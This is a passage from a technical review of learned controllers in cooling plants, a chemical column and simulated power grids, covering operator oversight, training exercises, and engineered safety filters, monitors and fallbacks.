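Suppose option A has a predicted use of 500 kW with a disagreement of 10, and option B has 490 kW with a disagreement of 30. A scores 510 and B scores 520, so the controller chooses A, the option it can predict better.

In 5% of decisions, however, the controller explored. It subtracted the disagreement instead of adding it, which gives A 490 and B 460, and then chose at random with a preference for low scores. At 288 decisions a day, it ran about 14 experiments daily. An operator who saw an odd setting might have been watching the controller gather data. The team also retrained the networks every day, so the controller was adaptive in regular operation.

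Engineers kept one of the twelve settings, the number of chillers running, under hand-written rules. A chiller was not allowed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, while the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

#### What the engineers had to correct

Early versions of the networks predicted well but ignored the controller's own actions, a fault also found in a model of the Syracuse office. Trane's rules had kept many settings constant, so the historical data hardly showed what those settings did. The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers already knew, such as that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. To help correct it, the team trained the networks only on data from the learned controller's own operation, even though the rules had produced about ten times as much.

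Writing down the limits was also difficult. The facility managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit exactly. The final list had 59 limits on the controller's actions as well as the 24 on their effects. Some limits conflicted, leaving the controller with no permitted action. In other cases, the engineers noticed that Trane's rules did things the learned controller was forbidden to do, so they relaxed the limits.

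The learned controller stayed within the 24 limits on effects most of the time, about as often as Trane's rules did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

#### What operators could do

Trane's rules ran each plant by default. The learned controller could act only after an operator flipped a switch, and either Trane or the developers could disable it if they were uncomfortable with its actions. The system also returned control to the rules automatically if the controller went too far past a limit or produced no action. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip the switch again before AI control could resume.

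The system removed the controller during the trials, which sometimes alerted the team to a problem with the sensor data. Automatic checks caught many such problems, but the team found others only through close monitoring.

One of the controller's better strategies was a learned correction for a difference between two sensors. It set a chiller to produce water at 47 °F, which looked like a mistake because the water supply had an upper limit of 45 °F. But the limit applied at the main supply sensor, and the chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher, so the water measured 45 °F where it mattered. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would deliver water at 47 °F, and the controller could break the limit until it had learned from new data. Luo and colleagues did see sensor readings jump after a recalibration. Operators therefore need to tell whoever maintains the controller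 about routine work, even when that work would hardly affect a fixed-rule controller.

Another strategy was easier to explain. Trane's rules kept the water that carries heat away from the chillers at a fixed target temperature. The learned controller often set a lower target, which made the cooling towers use more power but saved more power in the chillers.

### A distillation column in Japan

The column, at a plant in Yokkaichi, separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Its liquid level must stay steady while the plant uses as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain or snow can upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Neither PID loops nor the plant's more advanced control could handle two of the valves, so operators had been setting them by hand.

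The controller learned in a simulator that engineers built from the plant's design information. The companies then checked its behaviour against past records and live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. At this stage, operators typed its proposed valve positions into the control system themselves. The controller moved the valves directly only after these checks, with the plant's existing interlocks in place and a plan for dealing with an AI malfunction. Yokogawa says that operators then only had to monitor the column and that "basically, no human intervention was required".

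Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated case study, suggests that those 35 days went less smoothly. A member of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning several times to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators had a way to stop it but did not know when they should. Staff say that operators are now comfortable with the controller and have learned new techniques from watching it. It can adjust both valves at once, which a person cannot do.

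The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of operation. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable control and no observed problems while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. According to the case study, the controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the staff would like to narrow that to about 2%.

Yokogawa's 2023 announcement cites, as evidence of robustness, that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. However, according to the case study, a new version with higher stability started work in April 2022 after a scheduled shutdown. If both refer to the same shutdown, the year of operation is weaker evidence of how well a frozen controller copes with a changed plant.

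Staff also say they can stop the AI and return to normal control if anything goes wrong. Before the AI, operators adjusted these two valves by hand, so the fallback depends on having people who still know how to do that.

### Field results from 2025 and 2026

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 paper by Zhan and colleagues that reported energy savings of 14–21% in a working data centre. Their controller used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from existing records without experimenting on the equipment. This avoids the roughly 14 daily experiments of the commercial trials, but the controller can learn little about actions that the old rules never tried.

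The smaller research tests described earlier had more mixed results. The learned policy in Darmstadt did worse than the rules on the real network, and the Syracuse controller went wrong when conditions changed, but the controller tested in a real home saved energy.

### Power grids in simulation

In 2019, the French transmission operator RTE started Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions in which agents control simulated grids. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that the grids are simulated because reinforcement learning improves by trial and error, which rules out training on a physical network. The scores are therefore evidence about the methods, but not direct evidence about how they perform in service.

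An agent's main task is to keep power lines from overloading. If a line carries too much power for too long, it disconnects automatically and its power moves to other lines, which may then overload. The agent can disconnect or reconnect a line, change how equipment connects inside a substation, or change the output of power plants. Switching costs almost nothing, but changing output is expensive.

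The number of options makes the task difficult. In the simulated grids, each line, generator or group of consumers at a substation can connect to either of two metal bars, so every extra connection roughly doubles the number of arrangements. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) count 55 usable arrangements for a substation with seven connections in *RL2Grid*, and more than 65,000 for some substations in larger grids.

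The first competition used a small grid with 20 power lines, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). The winning agent combined Q-learning with imitation of existing examples. Learned control proved feasible, but *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reported an "important gap to optimality".

#### How the agents scored

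*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyses the 2020 competition, in which agents acted every five simulated minutes for a week at a time. A run ended as soon as any consumer lost supply. An immediate blackout scored −100, doing as well as an agent that never acted scored 0, and completing the week scored 80. Agents could earn up to 20 more points by reducing operating costs. The final score was the average over 24 different weeks.

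In one track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The best agent scored 59.26, and an expert system based on written rules scored about 25. An agent could reach an average similar to the winner's by scoring 80 in 18 of the weeks and 0 in the other six, so even the winner was far from reliable. The other track tested agents on shares of renewable energy that were absent from their training data, and the best score was 51.06. The new shares still lay between the lowest and highest in the training data, so this was a mild form of distribution shift.

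The top ten teams in both tracks all let their agents test an action in the simulator before taking it. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025) find that successful entries across several competitions typically combined learned agents with expert rules and simulated checks. Most intervened only when the grid was in danger. In 2021, an advanced expert system came second.

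RL2Grid, a benchmark built on the same simulator, measures how much of a month an agent keeps the grid running. On a grid with 14 substations, the best standard algorithm scored 74% alone and 99% with an added rule to do nothing while every line was below 95% of its capacity. On grids with 36 and 118 substations, no tested combination of algorithm and rule exceeded 29%, or about nine days. Marchesini and colleagues tested standard algorithms and limited computing time to 48 hours, so specialised agents may do better.

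An agent trained to respect limits on overloads and lost supply performed poorly even on the smallest grid, and its overloads were more severe than those of agents trained without the limits. Real grids are harder still, because they can have hundreds or thousands of connection points and operators must keep them able to survive the loss of any single component.

#### When the measurements are wrong

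Besides the random faults and the trained attacker described earlier, Tjhay and colleagues tested a simpler attack on their grid agent. The attack altered readings by up to 10% at every step. They chose that limit because earlier research suggested that the usual checks on grid data would miss errors of that size. The agent changed fewer than 2 actions per 1,000 steps and kept more than 90% of its normal reward and running time.

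The trained attacker did far more damage and changed about 53 actions per 1,000 steps. It chose when to attack and could also replace readings with zeros or very large numbers. An agent that tolerates constant small errors may therefore still fail when a few readings are wrong at a bad time.

The size of a disturbance was a poor predictor of recovery time. In one run, the grid returned to its undisturbed state about 20 steps (under two hours) after a large deviation, but took about 200 steps (nearly 17 hours) after a smaller one.

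### Gaps in the field record

The longest recorded runs come from companies that built or sold the controllers. These companies chose what to publish and had little reason to publicise failed trials, so the published savings are probably larger than a typical new installation would achieve. The clearest accounts of wrong actions come from university researchers, whose tests were much smaller.

Savings figures can also miss the worst hours. If a learned controller breaks a limit and the system hands control back to the rule-based controller, the resulting problems occur while the rule-based controller is in charge. A comparison of the hours each controller ran may then leave those problems out of the learned controller's record. To correct for this, a deployer would need a log of every time the learned controller was removed, why, and for how long.

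A trouble-free run, even when honestly reported, is weak evidence about rare events. Suppose a disturbance that the controller cannot handle occurs at random, once a year on average. A 35-day run has only about a 9% chance of including one. In the commercial cooling trials, the learned controller operated for about 45 days at each site, so the chance at each would be about 12%.

A year without a failure is weak evidence that a controller is reliable. By the rule of thumb used earlier for error rates, it shows with 95% confidence only that failures occur less than about three times a year. Showing that they occur less than once in ten years would take about 30 years without a failure, and the count restarts whenever engineers install a substantially different version. Thirty plants could provide that evidence in one year if their controllers and conditions were alike, but the controllers would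 remain untested against any hazard that no plant encountered that year.

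## Two views on what to teach operators

No service record is long enough to include every hazard, so operators will sometimes have to judge a learned controller in a situation nobody has rehearsed. One way to prepare them is to teach everyone involved how machine learning works in general. Another is to let operators practise with the controller they will supervise until they know where they can trust it. Both approaches take training time, and each can partly fill the gaps left by the other.

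### The case for general knowledge

Stadelmann and colleagues argue that everyone involved with a machine-learning system in a high-consequence setting, not only the operator, needs a basic grasp of how it works. They start from the fact that a system fitted to examples gives the output those examples make most plausible, which is not always the right one.

The system therefore tends to repeat patterns from the past, including the biases of the people who produced the data. Its mistakes usually come without warning. Because it reaches its answers differently from a person, some mistakes will occur in cases that a person finds easy.

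Someone who knows all this has realistic expectations of a particular system before working with it, and experience then refines them. Stadelmann and colleagues claim that the basic understanding speeds up this learning and also guides what people conclude from experience. For example, an operator who sees the tank's controller handle twenty heavy draws well might conclude that it can cope with heavy demand. An operator with the basic understanding would conclude only that it can cope with draws like those twenty, and would be more careful when the fire brigade opens a hydrant.

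Operators can also use this understanding to decide what to check. When a system that combines several sources of information makes a confident recommendation, the operator can pick a few signals that a person would normally look at, judge them separately and compare that judgement with the recommendation. By repeating such checks, the operator learns when the two agree.

Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the argument with two hypothetical cases. In one, a military system ranks possible targets by their resemblance to sites in earlier conflicts. It ranks one site highly, but an operator with local knowledge recognises the site as a civilian logistics operation that started after the training data were collected. The system has matched the pattern correctly, but the pattern no longer indicates a military target.

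They call the other case a "quiet failure". An anomaly detector flags sharp departures from what it has learned to treat as normal. If movements or communications change slowly, no single day stands out and the detector raises no alert, although the change might worry an experienced analyst. An analyst who understands how the detector defines normal can anticipate this failure.

The tank could also fail without triggering an alarm. Suppose a leak detector compares each day's gap between inflow and metered draw with the average gap over the previous seven days, and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds 0.5 litres per second. A leak then grows by 0.01 litres per second each day. Because the seven-day average lags four days behind, the difference stays at 0.04 litres per second and the alarm never sounds. After 100 days, the tank is losing one litre per second, or about 86 m³ a day. An operator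 who knows that the detector's baseline keeps changing would compare today's gap with the gap on the day the detector was installed.

These cases explain the argument but do not test it. Most of the cases in the paper are military, where feedback can be slow or absent. At the tank, a wrong command shows up in the level within minutes, so operators can learn more from experience than someone who may never find out whether a recommendation was right. Stadelmann and colleagues write that basic understanding "ensures" realistic expectations, but later concede that the limits of such teaching are not well known. Training could help people judge better when to rely on a system, but it could also leave them overconfident or dependent on brittle rules of thumb.

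### Knowing the system and knowing oneself

Stadelmann and colleagues want operators to have two kinds of awareness. Functional awareness means understanding how the system represents uncertainty, how its reliability changes with conditions, and when its confidence is misplaced. Behavioural awareness means understanding how stress, time pressure and bias affect the operator's own judgement. Research on decision-making has found that even experts can be overconfident, stick too closely to a first estimate and judge uncertain evidence inconsistently. Working with a machine adds automation bias, the tendency to accept its output without checking it enough.

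An operator can have one kind of awareness without the other. Suppose an operator knows that the tank's policy was trained on draws of up to five litres per second. Near the end of a night shift, the draw rises to six. The controller has worked well all month, so the operator leaves it alone. They had the functional awareness to spot the problem, but did not realise that tiredness and a month of good results made the operator less likely to check. A colleague who is alert to both influences but does not know about the five-litre limit would also leave the controller alone, having no reason to check it.

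Telling operators to be sceptical is not enough, because people who only watch and approve get bored and start approving mechanically. Stadelmann and colleagues therefore want operators to take an active part in decisions. Since nobody can repeat all of a machine's analysis, they recommend concentrating checks on anomalies, the edges of familiar conditions and decisions that cannot be reversed. A short "conditions changed?" check would look for missing data, degraded inputs, novelty and time pressure, and any of these would prompt closer verification, a second opinion or a delay.

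### What grid operators are told

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's power grid, published a more practical list in a November 2024 white paper. The list covers what users of an AI tool should know about the interface, confidence intervals, acceptable inputs, alerts and error reporting.

For the tank, knowing the interface would mean knowing which numbers on the screen are measurements, which are forecasts and which are the controller's commands. Knowing the acceptable inputs would include knowing their units. If an operator enters the production schedule in litres per minute and the controller expects litres per second, every planned draw is sixty times too large. Operators would need to know what triggers each alert and which problems trigger none. An error report would need to give the time, the readings and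 the controller version so that an engineer could reproduce the problem.

Confidence intervals need more explanation. Suppose the controller forecasts a draw of five litres per second at 06:00, with a 90% interval from four to seven. If its intervals are sound, the actual draw should fall inside them on about nine mornings in ten. Operators can check this by counting the mornings when the draw falls outside. Over 60 mornings, they should expect about six. If they count 14, the intervals are almost certainly too narrow, because sound intervals would produce 14 or more misses only about 0.2% of the time, assuming that the mornings are independent. Operators still cannot tell from a good record on ordinary mornings whether the interval allows for an unusual draw, such as an open hydrant.

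Operators can use such intervals only if the product displays them. Stadelmann and colleagues note that methods for estimating uncertainty exist but that commercial systems often lack them.

NERC's list draws on both approaches to training. Operators can apply their knowledge of what a 90% interval means to any tool, but they have to learn the acceptable inputs for each one.

Other bodies in the power industry also want people to know the basics. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, set up a working group in 2022 on machine learning in network operation. It says that all stakeholders must understand how mature these technologies are, what they require and what risks they bring. Texas RE (2026), a regional body that works under NERC, presented an introduction for industry in March, with slides covering basic terms and the difference between training a model and using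 it in real time.

In a draft of its *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), NERC has since named AI tools among the subjects that will take up most of its standards work over the next three years. However, none of the nine projects it plans to finish before changing its standards process in 2027 is about AI tools.

NERC is also a founding member of SAFERai.power, an initiative of the research institute EPRI to assess AI before utilities use it in grid operations. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the initiative will produce a framework of risks and failure modes, an open-source assessment toolkit, and templates in which vendors and utilities document the risks of each system. Completed templates could give trainers details of a particular system that a general course leaves out.

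### The case for practice

Air traffic controllers already work with tools they trust only in some situations. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed air traffic controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also held discussions, averaging an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college.

Some of the tools warn that two aircraft may come too close together. One air traffic controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts shown by one tool were never conflicts, so users had to get good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another estimated that 90% of a tool's output was "spot on" and reported taking more care in situations where it had caused trouble before.

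Procter and Rouncefield describe this knowledge as "trust contours", a mental map of where a tool deserves more or less trust. Users revise the map with experience and by talking to colleagues. UK air traffic controllers work in watches, teams that follow the same shift pattern, and members of a watch pass on tips about their tools. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that an imperfect AI tool can be useful as long as its users recognise when it is unreliable and know how to work around it.

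This is good evidence that skilled people develop detailed judgements about their tools, but it does not show that those judgements are correct. The study did not compare them with a record of which alerts were genuine. Watches also differ in how they use the same equipment, which could mean that several methods work or that some watches have learned bad habits. The study also did not cover the learning agents that Project Bluebird, the research programme behind it, is developing. Procter and Rouncefield expect that users will need formal training in those agents' strengths and weaknesses, as well as explanations that help them connect an agent's behaviour to the circumstances.

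#### Co-learning

AI4REALNET, a European research project on power grids, railways and air traffic, aims to build this kind of learning into the system. It calls the approach co-learning. The operator's feedback helps to train the system, and the system gives the operator information that improves their judgement, whereas in ordinary user training only the person learns.

Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) say in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that operators need to develop mental models of the process, the AI's abilities and limits, their own strengths and weaknesses, and how their decisions interact with those of colleagues. The models of the AI and of oneself correspond closely to functional and behavioural awareness.

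The interface can support this learning in four ways, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues call transparency, exploration, animation and mirroring. On the tank, transparency might be an on-screen note that the controller is filling early for the 06:00 draw. Exploration would let operators try a different inflow in a simulator and compare the results. Animation prompts operators to think, for example by asking for a prediction before the command appears. Mirroring shows operators patterns in their own behaviour, such as overriding the controller three times as often on night shifts.

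GridOptions is one of the first AI decision-support tools in a transmission operator's control room. It recommends ways to prevent overloaded power lines up to 24 hours ahead. Operators see several plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and carry out any changes themselves. Leyli-abadi and colleagues acknowledge that the current version does not directly address learning, trust or motivation, and that co-learning still has to be developed. They suggest letting operators enter their own plans for comparison, and alerting them when the tool recommends an action for the first time.

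Co-learning also requires a system that keeps learning after installation. Stadelmann and colleagues, who did part of their work within AI4REALNET, list this as an unsolved problem because new training can erase what a system learned earlier. Even if engineers solve it, what operators know about the system can become outdated as the system keeps learning.

Stadelmann and colleagues propose training sites called co-learning labs, where a team would use its AI system in staged operations and learn when the recommendations are reliable and which cues suggest that the system is missing something. Recordings of the exercises would later be used to train the system further. They therefore support practice as well as theory, but they doubt that people can learn reliably from practice alone if they don't know what causes the system's errors.

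### Where the two views part

General knowledge transfers between systems. An operator who moves from the tank to a boiler with a different learned controller still knows to ask what data the controller was trained on, whether it is still learning and what its confidence figures mean. But general knowledge may not be enough to judge whether a particular command is right. When the cooling controller described earlier set a chiller to 47 °F, operators with general training would have known that the setting might be a mistake or a clever correction, but they could tell which only if they knew that two of the plant's sensors disagreed.

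A general course can also be wrong about a particular system. Most controllers are frozen, so a course might reasonably teach operators to expect that. This would have misled operators at the commercial cooling plants, where the controllers were retrained daily.

Operators learn the missing details through practice, but mostly about events that happen often. Suppose the tank's controller fails in a particular way once a year on average, at random times, and four crews share the work equally. Each crew has about a 22% chance of seeing the failure in a year. If the crews tell each other what they see, each has about a 63% chance of seeing or hearing about it, but there is still more than a one in three chance that nobody has seen it.

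Updates reduce these chances further. If a new version arrives every six months and earlier experience no longer applies, one crew has about a 12% chance of seeing the failure before the next update, and the four crews together have about a 39% chance. Operators may not know an update has happened. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a consultancy's blog post, warns that a vendor's model update can change a tool's behaviour without the utility's change process detecting it.

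A simulator can produce rare events on demand, but someone has to choose which ones to include. General knowledge of learning-based controllers helps with that choice, because people who have it know to look for unfamiliar combinations of inputs, slow changes and badly chosen rewards. Operators then need practice to learn what their particular controller does in those situations.

### A half-day exercise for the tank's operators

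The following exercise is an untested example that combines both approaches. Experiments would have to show whether it improves operators' judgement. It does not cover manual takeover, which needs separate drills. It lasts four hours, including a 20-minute break, and requires the engineer who trained the policy, the plant's logs and a simulator that runs the exact version of the policy in use.

The policy in this example is frozen. Within its training range, it commands an inflow equal to the draw, plus one litre per second for every 10 cm the level is below target, or minus one for every 10 cm above. It adds another litre per second during the 20 minutes before a scheduled heavy draw. Its training data included draws of up to five litres per second.

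| Part | Minutes | What operators should be able to do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a curve | 40 | Explain why good results in familiar conditions say little about unfamiliar ones, and look for slow changes |
| Using a fact sheet | 30 | Tell whether current conditions are within this controller's training range |
| Predicting commands | 80 | Predict ordinary commands, give the reason, and recognise when no prediction is justified |
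| Checking one's own judgement | 40 | Notice when the screen or time pressure is overriding a sound calculation |
| Starting a shared notebook | 30 | Pass on useful experience and know when it may be out of date |

#### Extending a curve

The engineer hands out a chart of the policy's commands when the tank is at its target level and the draw is between one and five litres per second. The points form a straight line. Each operator extends the line to a draw of twelve and writes down the command it gives. Most will probably write twelve, because they know the inflow has to replace the water leaving the tank.

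The engineer then runs the case in the simulator, and the policy commands six. Its curve has flattened out because it had no training examples beyond five. If the command stayed at six, the level would fall 18 cm a minute and the tank would empty in about 11 minutes. The operators extended the line using their knowledge of water, which the policy lacks.

For slow changes, the engineer shows daily charts from several months in which limescale narrowed the inlet. No chart looks unusual next to the one from the day before. The operators see that the level has dropped from 2.00 m to 1.93 m only when they put the first and last charts side by side.

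#### Using a fact sheet

The operators receive one page about this controller. It covers the five subjects on NERC's list and adds the version number, the training range and whether the policy is still learning. They use the page to sort ten sets of readings by whether they fall within the training range.

A level of 1.95 m with a draw of 4.5 litres per second at midday is within the range. With a draw of 5.5 litres per second it is outside, although the reading would not look alarming on the screen. The hardest card shows a draw of 4.8 litres per second at 03:00. The draw and the hour each appear in the training data, but never together. According to the fact sheet, no night-time draw in the data exceeded one litre per second.

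#### Predicting commands

The operators work through sixteen cases. For each one, they write down which command they expect and why before the simulator shows the answer.

When the level is 1.90 m, the draw is three litres per second and nothing is scheduled, the policy commands four litres per second. Three replace the draw and one corrects the low level. At 2.00 m, with the same draw and a heavy draw due in fifteen minutes, it also commands four, but the extra litre is for early filling. At 1.90 m with the heavy draw due, it commands five. An operator who writes four here has probably missed one of the two reasons for adding a litre.

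Four of the sixteen cases are outside the training range. For these, the correct answer is that no prediction is justified, and an operator who happens to write the right number gets no credit.

#### Checking one's own judgement

Each operator gets ten cards with a starting level, an inflow and a draw. The operator calculates what the level will be after a few minutes, writes it down and turns the card over to see what the screen showed. The operator may then change the answer. On three cards, the engineer has altered the screen reading.

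For example, the tank starts at 2.00 m and receives 4.5 litres per second for six minutes while users draw 3 litres per second. The level should rise by 27 cm to 2.27 m, but the card shows a screen reading of 2.09 m. An operator who crosses out 2.27 and writes 2.09 has trusted the screen over a correct calculation. The operator should instead keep both numbers and check the second gauge.

Operators do five cards without a time limit and five with thirty seconds for each. They count how often they wrongly changed an answer under each condition. The engineer doesn't collect the results, so nobody has a reason to hide a mistake.

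#### Starting a shared notebook

Each operator writes up one case that surprised them in a notebook, with the readings, the expected command, the actual command and the version number. The notebook then stays in the control room, where all four crews can add to it and read it at the start of a shift.

Before a new version goes into service, the engineer runs the same sixteen cases on it. If three of the commands differ from the old ones by more than 0.2 litres per second, the crews practise those three cases again before the change. The engineer also reruns the cases in the notebook and marks any entry that no longer holds. Matching results do not prove that the new version behaves like the old one in every situation, so the crews check it more closely during its first weeks and add new entries to the notebook.

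## The view that engineered limits should carry the safety

Operators cannot practise every case they will meet, and a new version of the controller can make their practice out of date. Engineers who favour built-in limits therefore do not want safety to depend on how well people know the learned controller. They put a separate mechanism between it and the equipment to change or block any command that would take the process past a stated limit. Operators then need to know the limits, the fallback that takes over when the controller is switched off, and what triggers the switch, but they need not foresee every action of the controller.

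Engineered limits are attractive mainly because they can be simple. A policy may have many thousands of weights, but the rule that the tank level must stay below 3.00 m fits on one line, and an engineer can check it. The rule also stays the same when engineers retrain the policy. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which is identical to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, favours an architecture that tolerates failures over one that relies only on better AI.

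### From the learned controller to the valve

The full arrangement has four parts. The learned controller proposes a command, a monitor checks whether the inputs resemble the training data, a safety filter checks the command against the limits, and a fallback takes over when the learned controller cannot safely continue. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act on the physical world, describes a version in which the learned controller proposes commands at a slow rate and a faster protection layer checks them.

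That layer also checks that each command is recent. An inflow of 0.010 m³/s is harmless when the tank is at 2.00 m and users are drawing 0.004 m³/s. If the policy's computer then freezes and the valve keeps following the old command, the level passes 3.00 m in under six minutes.

#### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that checks each input against its own training range would miss the hardest card in the operators' exercise, a draw of 4.8 litres per second at 03:00, because the flow and the time are each within range and only their combination is new. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, simple boundaries are unlikely to find such gaps, particularly when a system has many inputs.

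A monitor can instead measure the distance from a reading to the nearest training example, counting one litre per second, or one hour, as one unit. If the nearest example to the 03:00 draw is a draw of 4.8 litres per second at 06:00, the 03:00 draw is three units away. Engineers can set the threshold by taking ordinary readings that they kept out of training and finding the distance that only 0.1% of them exceed. If that distance is 0.5 units, the monitor flags the 03:00 draw at once.

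This monitor will also flag about 0.1% of ordinary minutes, or 43 in a 30-day month. If one unfamiliar situation arises each month and the monitor catches it, only one flag in 44 is genuine. CISA advises operators to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones, and warns that alarm errors can distract operators and cause unnecessary downtime. Waiting for three flags in a row would remove most isolated false alarms but delay the response by two minutes, during which the tank level could rise 36 cm at the flows above.

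Other monitors use signs of uncertainty in the learned system, such as disagreement between the networks in the commercial cooling controller. These signs need careful calibration. If the monitor is itself a learned system, engineers must also show that it will not fail in the same situations as the controller.

Whether a learned component helps or harms can depend on a guard that checks for unfamiliar conditions. In *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026), a learned energy model improved a controller only when such a guard was present. Without it, the controller exploited the model's errors outside its data and behaved in physically absurd ways.

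#### The safety filter

The tank is at 2.90 m and users are drawing 0.004 m³/s. The controller asks for an inflow of 0.010 m³/s for the next minute. The filter predicts the result with the tank model:

2.90 + 30 × (0.010 − 0.004) = 3.08 m

This would break the limit, so the filter looks for the permitted inflow *u* that is closest to the one proposed:

minimise (u − 0.010)²
subject to 2.90 + 30 × (u − 0.004) ≤ 3.00 and u ≥ 0

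The level limit restricts *u* to at most 0.004 + 0.10/30, or about 0.0073 m³/s. The filter commands that inflow, which gives a predicted level of exactly 3.00 m. If the controller's output had been 0.006 m³/s, the filter would have passed it unchanged.

With several valves, the same idea becomes a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers can often solve quickly. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, design such a filter for industrial systems, with one parameter that sets how strongly it intervenes. A control barrier function measures how much room is left before a limit, and the filter restricts how fast the process may use up that room. A simple version for the tank is:

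3.00 − next level ≥ (1 − α) × (3.00 − level)

With α at 1, this is the original limit. With α at 0.5, the tank's level may rise by at most half of the remaining room each minute. From 2.90 m it may rise only to 2.95 m in the next minute, which caps the inflow at about 0.0057 m³/s. The level approaches its limit more gently, but the filter intervenes more often.

A filter that checks only one minute ahead can let the tank reach a point where no command can keep the level within its limit. For example, a slow valve may be able to cut the inflow by at most 0.002 m³/s each minute. The level is 2.70 m, the draw is 0.004 m³/s and the controller commands an inflow of 0.010 m³/s. The filter allows this because the level would be 2.88 m after one minute. Even if the valve then closes as fast as it can, the level reaches 3.00 m a minute later and 3.06 m a minute after that.

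Predictive safety filters avoid this problem. Before passing a command, they check that a backup sequence of commands would stay within the limits and end in a safe state. For the slow valve, such a filter would limit the inflow to about 0.0093 m³/s.

*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a real-car test of a learned filter with this kind of foresight, in which a human driver tried to race around an oval track. The filter slowed the car before turns, mostly did not intervene on the straights and kept the car on the track when the driver misjudged a turn. Because the commands came from a person, the test illustrates that a filter can work without information about how commands are produced.

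Some filters change commands that are already within the limits. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) proposes one that estimates the total correction needed over time, so it can make a small change now to avoid larger ones later. An operator who assumes that filters change only unsafe commands would misread these interventions.

#### The fallback

A Simplex architecture switches control from the advanced controller to a verified backup when needed. For the tank, the backup could be the PI loop. The Bureau of Indian Standards text also allows a simple safe action, such as turning off the power. Closing the inlet would prevent an overflow, but a tank at 2.90 m would then run dry in 24 minutes at a draw of 0.004 m³/s.

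The switch has to happen while the backup can still reach a safe state, and the backup has to start correctly. Suppose the PI loop runs in the background for an eight-hour shift while the learned policy holds the level at 1.93 m. Its integral term keeps accumulating an error of 0.07 m that the loop cannot correct. With Ki at 0.00001, the term reaches about 0.020 m³/s, so on taking over the loop would command an inflow twenty litres per second too high. Engineers prevent this by resetting the integral term at the switch so that the loop's first command equals the current inflow.

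*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) finds that researchers have paid relatively little attention to how filters intervene, and that most filters use all-or-nothing logic. If the tank's filter closed the valve whenever it rejected a command, a request for 0.0073 m³/s would pass and a request for 0.0074 m³/s would cut the inflow to zero. An operator could easily mistake that jump for a valve fault.

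### When the filter's model or sensors are wrong

The filter allowed 0.0073 m³/s because it believed that users were drawing 0.004. Now let a large user shut off, so that the real outflow falls to 0.001, while a stuck flow meter still shows 0.004. The filter makes the same calculation as before, but the tank does something else:

2.90 + 30 × (0.0073 − 0.001) ≈ 3.09 m

The level would have been higher without the filter, at 3.17 m, but the filter still failed to keep it within the limit. A wrong level reading can stop the filter from intervening at all. If the gauge reads 20 cm low, a true level of 2.90 m appears as 2.70 m, and the filter passes the original request for 0.010 m³/s.

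The high-level switch would catch both errors, because it uses neither the flow meter nor the main gauge. In the first case it would close the inlet after about half a minute. Having a filter is therefore a poor reason to remove an independent interlock.

Engineers can also give the filter a margin. If they set it for an outflow as low as 0.001 m³/s, it allows an inflow of only 0.0043 m³/s at 2.90 m, which is safe in the first case. If they set it for no outflow at all, it allows 0.0033 m³/s, which is less than users normally draw. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that overly simple limits can make a learned component behave like the limiter, which removes the reason for installing the learned component.

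Wabersich and colleagues describe a filter that guarantees the process stays within its limits as long as disturbances stay within an assumed bound. They also offer a faster, learned approximation for systems with little computing time. The formal guarantee applies only to the exact version, so deployers need to know which one they have bought.

The word "barrier" can also mislead, because a supplier may use it for either a check on every live command or a feature of the training. Su and colleagues list shielding, projection (moving a command to the nearest permitted one) and safety layers among the methods that can in theory guarantee hard limits. They list barrier-function methods that modify the learning process among those that only encourage a policy to respect limits.

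Results on hardware can be modest. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports a test in which a robot arm had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The safety rate was 40% for a safety-filter baseline and 30% for an MPC baseline, even though the arm moved slowly as a precaution. A new controller that planned for safety and performance together reached 80%. We can't predict from one robot task how a filter would perform on a tank, but a deployer should ask for tests on the real equipment.

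### A shield on a simulated power grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a filter, or shield, on the simulator used in the grid competitions. At each step, the policy proposes either to do nothing or to disconnect one power line. The shield simulates the result one step ahead. If any line would exceed its limit, the shield blocks the proposal and normally does nothing instead.

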